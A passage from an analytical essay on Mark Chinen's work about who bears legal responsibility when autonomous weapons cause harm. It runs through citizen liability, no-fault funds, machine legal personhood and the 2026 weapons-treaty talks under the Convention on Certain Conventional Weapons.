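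Some international lawyers would object that none of this matters, because they can assign responsibility to a state without deciding what a state really is. James Crawford, who guided the 2001 articles to completion, treated the state as a legal status, a fact in the way that a treaty is. Chinen replies that people feel the cost of reparations in their lives, and that law which strays too far from that reality risks losing legitimacy. This is a good reason to care about citizens, but it does not prove that states are emergent systems. Chinen himself says it remains to be seen whether complexity theory describes social groups literally or only by analogy. His case for charging citizens depends more on the moral arguments that follow.

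### Reasons for making citizens pay

Philosophers of group responsibility disagree about whether a group can be blamed. Some think an army or a company can be, because it has lasting procedures for making decisions, while a crowd at a match cannot. Others, including the political theorist Colin Wight, reply that only individuals act, even when they use a state's structures to do so. The law has largely settled this question for states by allowing them to incur obligations, but it remains unclear when a group's liability should pass to its members. Chinen examines four possible grounds for passing it on.

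**Support for the act.** A citizen who helped commit the wrong can fairly be held responsible for it, and Chinen does not dispute this. That includes the commander in version (a) and perhaps some officials, but not the general public, because people who merely approved of the war did not choose the target.

One argument is that citizens benefit from living in a state and so should share its burdens. Chinen, following the philosopher Richard Vernon, replies that the burdens may far exceed the benefits and that most people are born into a state without choosing its benefits. States also protect some vulnerable people without expecting anything in return. It would be strange to justify cutting a disabled child's care because the child had benefited from it.

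Amy Sepinwall argues that citizenship includes a commitment to face judgement together with one's fellow citizens. Chinen answers that most people never made that commitment and cannot realistically emigrate. He sees holding them responsible on this basis as another form of liability by association.

Anna Stilz argues that citizens of a democracy can be responsible for what it does because a democracy takes their rights into account when it acts. Chinen objects that a majority cannot waive the rights of a minority, and that voters have little real control over a modern state. He adds that the argument might create an odd incentive by excusing dictatorships from paying because their citizens never consented. This last objection is the weakest, since a dictatorship could remain liable even if its citizens had more reason to complain about paying than citizens of a democracy.

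The 2016 article applies this literature to autonomous machines, partly because armies, governments and manufacturers will be using them. Footnote 79 repeats a 2014 passage almost word for word. The passage describes citizens who pay for a state's wrong, without being at fault, as liable by association. Chinen does not trace the cost of a weapon's error to a particular taxpayer, but doing so is a natural extension of his argument.

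### Paying without blame

Avia Pasternak, a political philosopher whom Chinen discusses in both articles, separates punishment from liability. Punishment expresses anger and moral judgement, so she would not pass it on to innocent members of a group. Liability compensates people who were harmed, and she thinks members may share its cost even if they are not personally at fault.

She considers three ways to divide the cost. Suppose a tribunal awards $50 million against a state of 5 million people. The figures here and below are invented.

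- **In proportion to involvement.** If an inquiry traced the wrong equally to 50 officers and officials, each would owe $1 million. Pasternak considers this method the fairest but the hardest to apply, because involvement is often difficult to measure. Few of the 50 could pay anyway.
- **At random.** The state could draw 5,000 names and charge each person $10,000. Most people would pay nothing, but the unlucky ones would be scapegoats.
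- **Equally.** Everyone would owe $10. Pasternak regards this as the best compromise.

Chinen replies that equal shares still need a justification. In a footnote he grants that criminal punishment carries stronger condemnation than a duty to pay, but calls the two problems "analytically the same", because in both a person bears the consequences of someone else's act. This understates the difference, because a criminal conviction is a finding that the person did wrong, and having to pay a $10 share of an award involves no such finding.

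Taxpayers routinely fund their state's liabilities without anyone blaming them. For example, when an army truck crushes a parked car, the treasury can pay the owner. This largely answers the complaint about guilt by association. It also suggests that "strict liability", which Chinen uses in 2014 to describe passing costs to citizens, fits the taxpayer's position better than the state's, because taxpayers contribute regardless of what they did, while the state owes reparation only if it broke a rule.

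The reply does not fully explain why the taxpayers should pay. The best answer is that someone has to bear the loss, and leaving it with the passengers' families would be worse. The families have even less connection with the launch than the taxpayers do, and the taxpayers can divide the cost among millions. Chinen acknowledges that fairness seems to favour the injured side, though he adds that human rights law generally does not allow a state to protect one country's citizens at the expense of another's.

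That concern is serious when an award is large enough to affect basic services. Chinen says that making citizens pay does not normally violate their human rights in itself, but a large award could leave a poor state unable to meet its duties to them. A $10 charge for one bus is unlikely to do that, but claims from a long war in which the same software error destroyed hundreds of vehicles might.

The 2001 articles do not expressly limit compensation to protect the population of the state that pays. Their drafters rejected a clause that would have restricted reparations depriving people of their means of subsistence, partly because they feared abuse. Chinen proposes that tribunals consider the gravity of the wrong, the harm to the victims, the effect on the paying state's human rights obligations and the availability of less damaging remedies. Governments could also direct scarce services to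 those who need them most. He calls these measures second-best. They have some precedent, since the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that reparations may sometimes need a limit if they would prevent a state from meeting its people's basic needs. But any reduction would leave the victims' families with less compensation.

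## How Chinen expects the law and the weapons to change

Chinen argues that legal responsibility and autonomous machines co-evolve, each influencing how the other develops. He takes the underlying idea from the law professor Jack Balkin, whose *Cultural Software* (1998) treats everything in a culture, from technology to legal concepts, as a kind of tool.

In Balkin's account, people meet a new situation with the tools they already have. They find several uses for each tool, and some have unforeseen results that change the situation, so people then have to modify the tool. In an interview, AI and Faith's *On Autonomous Vehicles, AI Bias, and Law*, Chinen calls this habit of working with whatever is at hand "bricolage". For example, lawyers might draw on the old law on animals and hold the owner of an AI system strictly liable if it slips out of the owner's control, as they do the owner of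 a wild animal. For weapons that would be a new rule, since international law does not generally make states responsible for their objects.

Chinen thinks existing law already permits and guides the development of autonomous machines, because designers and policymakers use current liability rules to decide what counts as a problem. He finds this more accurate than some commentators' view that technology is running ahead of the law. He mentions that the laws of war affect design but does not work through an example, which the bus case can supply. If courts convicted commanders who knew about a defect, as in version (b), officers would want better test reports before approving a launch. Armies would demand those reports from manufacturers. More errors would then become foreseeable, and courts could expect more of later commanders.

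The general thesis that law and technology co-evolve is hard to disprove, because almost any history of the two would fit it, but Chinen's specific forecasts are easier to check. He expects ideas about responsibility to change only slightly, designers to put more effort into machines that obey the law, and their success to strengthen calls to treat machines as moral agents. He also assumes that governments will not limit the machines' development soon. His clearest recommendation, which concerns human rights, came later, in the 2023 book.

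### Changing the idea of responsibility

As one way to close an accountability gap, Chinen considers public or private insurance schemes that would compensate victims for damage by autonomous machines without proof of fault. Such schemes spread the risk, and they have some moral support in Peter Singer's argument that anyone who can help another person without harm to himself has a duty to do so.

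But an injury alone does not justify making people who did not cause it pay, and the scheme would still need a fair way to divide the cost. Insurance also creates a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else covers the losses. Chinen's last objection is that victims may lose something when nobody has to answer for the harm.

Chinen's evidence that money alone may not make injured people whole is weak. He infers this from a survey of 934 survivors of road accidents in a no-fault compensation system, in which Jason Thompson and colleagues found that those who held others responsible recovered less well. He concedes that the researchers do not draw this conclusion, and that nobody knows whether the survivors would have done better if the people they blamed had suffered some consequence. He also cites a study in which people who blamed themselves for a crash had higher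 rates of depression.

Chinen is writing about autonomous machines in general here, but a no-fault fund would suit version (c) of the bus case, where the error is unforeseeable. The families could collect without first proving that an honest mistake breaks the rule of distinction. Human Rights Watch objects that such schemes involve no condemnation. This objection is weak in version (c), because nobody deserves condemnation, but strong in version (b), because an army could treat payments from the fund as the price of using a munition it knows to be defective. A fund would therefore have to operate alongside prosecutions and claims against the state.

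Another option is to keep the idea of fault but apply it to something larger than a person. F. Allan Hanson, who proposes treating human and machine as one agent, starts from the idea that a woman driving a car is in some sense a different agent from the same woman on a bicycle. She can do more and has more to answer for, and a president with nuclear launch codes has still more. Hanson accepts that moral responsibility requires freedom and awareness of consequences, which only the human has. But responsibility also requires an action, so he concludes that it belongs to the whole "extended agency" if the human could not have acted without the machine.

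Besides the unfairness of making the human bear the whole sanction, Chinen sees a problem in deciding who belongs to such an agency. A person joins and leaves many of them in a day, for example by driving a car or using a computer. Some last for years, while others cause serious harm almost as soon as they form. The munition in the bus case flew for forty minutes and destroyed itself. It is hard to say whether the agent that hit the bus included the crew, the commander, the testers or the company. A court that tried to decide would probably go back to asking what each person did and knew, which is the inquiry Hanson wanted to replace.

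Chinen concludes that beliefs about individual responsibility are so fundamental that they will change only "at the margins". Some research he cites on the trolley problem complicates this conclusion. In the problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In one study, 90 per cent of respondents said a human should divert it. When Peter Danielson asked about a train operated by a robot, only 37 per cent said the robot should divert it, and a surprising number blamed the victims for being on the track. The figures come from separate studies, and Danielson acknowledges methodological problems. Still, they suggest that people may assign blame differently when a machine is involved, even if their general beliefs about responsibility stay the same.

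### Building weapons that obey the law

If people will not accept much responsibility by association, Chinen expects them to put more faith in preventing the harm. The simplest method is to program a weapon with the laws of war. Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney, in a 2008 report on military robots that he discusses, give three reasons why this will not be enough:

- Weapons will become more autonomous.
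- They will meet conditions that their designers did not anticipate, or armies will use them in places they were not built for.
- The technology will be so complex that engineers will struggle to predict how a system responds to new information.

Chinen adds that many legal questions arise only after the event, when someone has to decide whether the machine's action was a violation. Programming in advance does not always help with that. Version (c) shows a more basic limit, because even a munition perfectly coded with a rule against attacking civilian vehicles would have hit the bus after its software misclassified the bus as a troop carrier. Chinen quotes Wendell Wallach on this point, who asks how a system would recognise that it was in an ethically significant situation at all.

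Lin, Bekey and Abney, like Wallach and Colin Allen, therefore recommend a hybrid. Engineers would give the machine general top-down rules, such as Kant's categorical imperative, and let it refine its behaviour from the bottom up by learning from particular cases. The rules cover many situations but are vague, and the learning is supposed to make them specific. According to Chinen, the US Office of Naval Research offered a $7.5 million grant in 2014 for work on robots that reason morally.

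The hybrid design makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Chinen reports an example from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, in which a Mars rover learns from the terrain it crosses and later falls into a hole. The operator gave no wrong command, the programmer implemented the algorithm correctly, and the rover's decision depended on experience it gained after landing. Chinen does not connect this example with the hybrid design, but learning in the field might make a weapon better at telling buses from troop carriers while making its next decision harder to foresee. Boulanin and colleagues think a weapon whose effects nobody can sufficiently foresee is most likely unlawful. An army could reduce this trade-off by letting the software learn only during development and testing it again after every change.

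Patrick Hew rejects the premise that such machines could be moral agents. A mousetrap senses and catches a mouse on its own, he argues, but nobody blames the mousetrap, because people designed the rules it follows. He thinks the same holds for foreseeable AI, however many generations separate a program from its makers. Chinen calls this argument "in a sense" unanswerable, though Hew allows an exception for a neural network that really supplied its own rules. Hew's view keeps responsibility with humans in principle, but it does not help a prosecutor find the person who had the required intent or knowledge.

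Testing could partly settle whether software can apply distinction well enough, but the Ukrainian drone tests do not, because a pilot had already chosen the vehicle. A test of distinction would have to mix civilian vehicles with military ones, in dust and poor light, and count the wrong attacks. Proportionality would be harder to test because reasonable commanders can disagree about the right answer. Somebody would also have to decide beforehand how much civilian harm the software may cause for a given military gain. Chinen sees the same difficulty in the trolley problem, where the designer has to choose an outcome and may then have to answer for that choice.

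### Punishing machines and giving them legal status

Some writers want to go further and hold the machine itself accountable. J. Storrs Hall argues that a threat can deter a rational machine just as it deters a person. In an example that Chinen retells, a robot that maximizes its money can pick up either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. A $6 fine for taking the $10 bill would leave it only $4, so the robot takes the $5 bill.

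The roboticist's fine can work as a number in the system's calculations, but it is hard to see what it adds to ordinary programming. Peter Asaro objects that it leaves out other purposes of punishment, including retribution, reform and the deterrence of others. Writers have also suggested confining a system to one part of cyberspace, deleting it without a backup or banning its use. Sparrow replies that punishment requires suffering, which leads Chinen to ask whether it would be ethical to build a machine that could feel something like pain. None of these penalties would have saved the bus, because a penalty for hitting civilians could affect the munition's behaviour only if it recognised them. The munition no longer existed after the strike, so it could not be punished either. Withdrawing the whole model would be sensible, but as a safety measure rather than a punishment.

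Giving machines legal status is more practical, because the law already treats ships and corporations as persons without requiring them to have minds. Samir Chopra and Laurence White think it would help people who could not easily prove a product defective, and other writers suggest minimum capital or insurance for each machine. Chinen notes in a footnote that the money would still have to come from some human group, unless machines could earn and keep an income. In the AI and Faith interview, he adds that a machine with funds of its own begins to look like a property owner, which is a small step towards legal rights.

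Chinen expects three pressures to push in this direction: the convenience of having someone to sue, the human tendency to see machines as people, and engineers' success in building machines that behave well. He finds it ironic that people's dislike of sharing responsibility for others could lead them to create beings that are partly alien and partly like themselves. He is describing a possible long-term path, and in the interview he says that AI systems resembling people seem "very far in the future".

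This is the least convincing part of the forecast for weapons. Any compensation from a munition with legal status would have to come from the army that owned it, so the families would gain little they could not get from a claim against the state. An army might gain a great deal if it could blame the munition. The path Chinen describes also conflicts directly with the Geneva principle that accountability cannot pass to machines. It seems more plausible for trading programs and cars.

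### Prohibition

Governments could also interrupt co-evolution by prohibiting some of the machines. Chinen sets this possibility aside in the 2016 footnote where he forecasts no legal limits in the near term, and assumes that there will be no upper limit on how sophisticated machines become. He recognises that people raise concerns about autonomous machines most often when they are weapons.

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The same year, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres went further and called for a treaty by 2026, according to *Introduction to Research Handbook on Warfare and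 Artificial Intelligence* (Geiß and Lahmann, 2024). The treaty would prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons.

Support for negotiations grew over the next three years. The Netherlands, which chaired the expert group, developed a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 states did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, had already backed some form of action in December 2024, when it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against the resolution. Such resolutions do not bind states.

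The expert group finished its work in September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the group's final report understated progress but thought it an adequate basis for a treaty. The decision then fell to the convention's review conference in November.

The major military powers were divided before the conference opened. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules and argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. The United States proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany wanted negotiations that left the legal status open, according to a Human Rights Watch representative. Most parties wanted a binding agreement, and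 the chair proposed to negotiate one within two years. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

That majority did not get the treaty negotiations it wanted. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened over the last two days. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold is openly critical of the outcome and relies partly on what delegates said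 in the corridors, but the broadcaster CNA also attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

Work on the new instrument is now due to run until 2028, so the Secretary-General's target is out of reach. Chinen's forecast has therefore been right so far, although the evidence supports one of his reasons better than the other. The weapons' perceived advantages have clearly mattered. Badell and Christie (2026), in *The global governance of lethal autonomous weapons and the future of warfare*, argue that the war in Ukraine has decisively pushed the development of these weapons since 2022. His other reason was that the threat to most individuals is diffuse, but most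 governments in the talks have asked for a treaty anyway. The obstacle in Geneva was the consensus rule, which lets a few states that expect to benefit from the weapons block a treaty. Supporters could write one in another forum, but it would bind only the states that joined.

The drafts also fit Balkin's account of how people use old tools. During the week, delegates considered a sentence under which the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Even a successful negotiation might have produced a more detailed version of humanitarian law that raised much the same questions about knowledge and foreseeability.

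### Human rights as the measure

The chapters of Chinen's 2019 book, *Law and Autonomous Machines*, follow the same path as his 2016 article. They move from existing law through individual and group responsibility to law-abiding machines, moral machines and machines as legal subjects. The final chapter, "Trigger events", has no counterpart among the article's headings.

In the AI and Faith interview, given before the 2023 book was published, Chinen describes international AI governance as a mixture of hard norms, such as legislation, and soft norms, such as companies' codes of ethics. States, international organisations, technology firms, programmers and academics all contribute, and no strong set of international rules stands above the rest. The book's abstract calls the result a nascent transnational law. Chinen concludes that AI law should be measured against international human rights,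 which he says in the interview would at least give nations a common language for debating its effects.

The weapons talks resemble this picture in one respect, since delegates seriously considered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. But voluntary norms offer little protection in war. A manufacturer's code of ethics might stop it from selling a munition, but would not give the families of people killed by one a legal claim against the army that used it.

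Chinen does not say in the interview how human rights would apply on a battlefield, where humanitarian law also governs attacks. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the right to life still protects people against arbitrary killing during hostilities, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. Judging a decision to attack by human rights therefore largely means applying the rules of distinction and proportionality. It would not settle whether the honest error in version (c) was a violation.

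Human rights law could make more difference after the attack. It can require a state to investigate deaths, and some treaties let individuals bring claims themselves, so the families would not have to wait for a government to act for them. But lawyers disagree about how far a state's human rights duties extend to people it attacks on territory it does not control. The bus was behind enemy lines, so the families might have to show that those duties applied before a court would consider how the passengers died. Human rights law would also restrict the same munition much more tightly outside armed conflict, where police may generally kill only to protect life.
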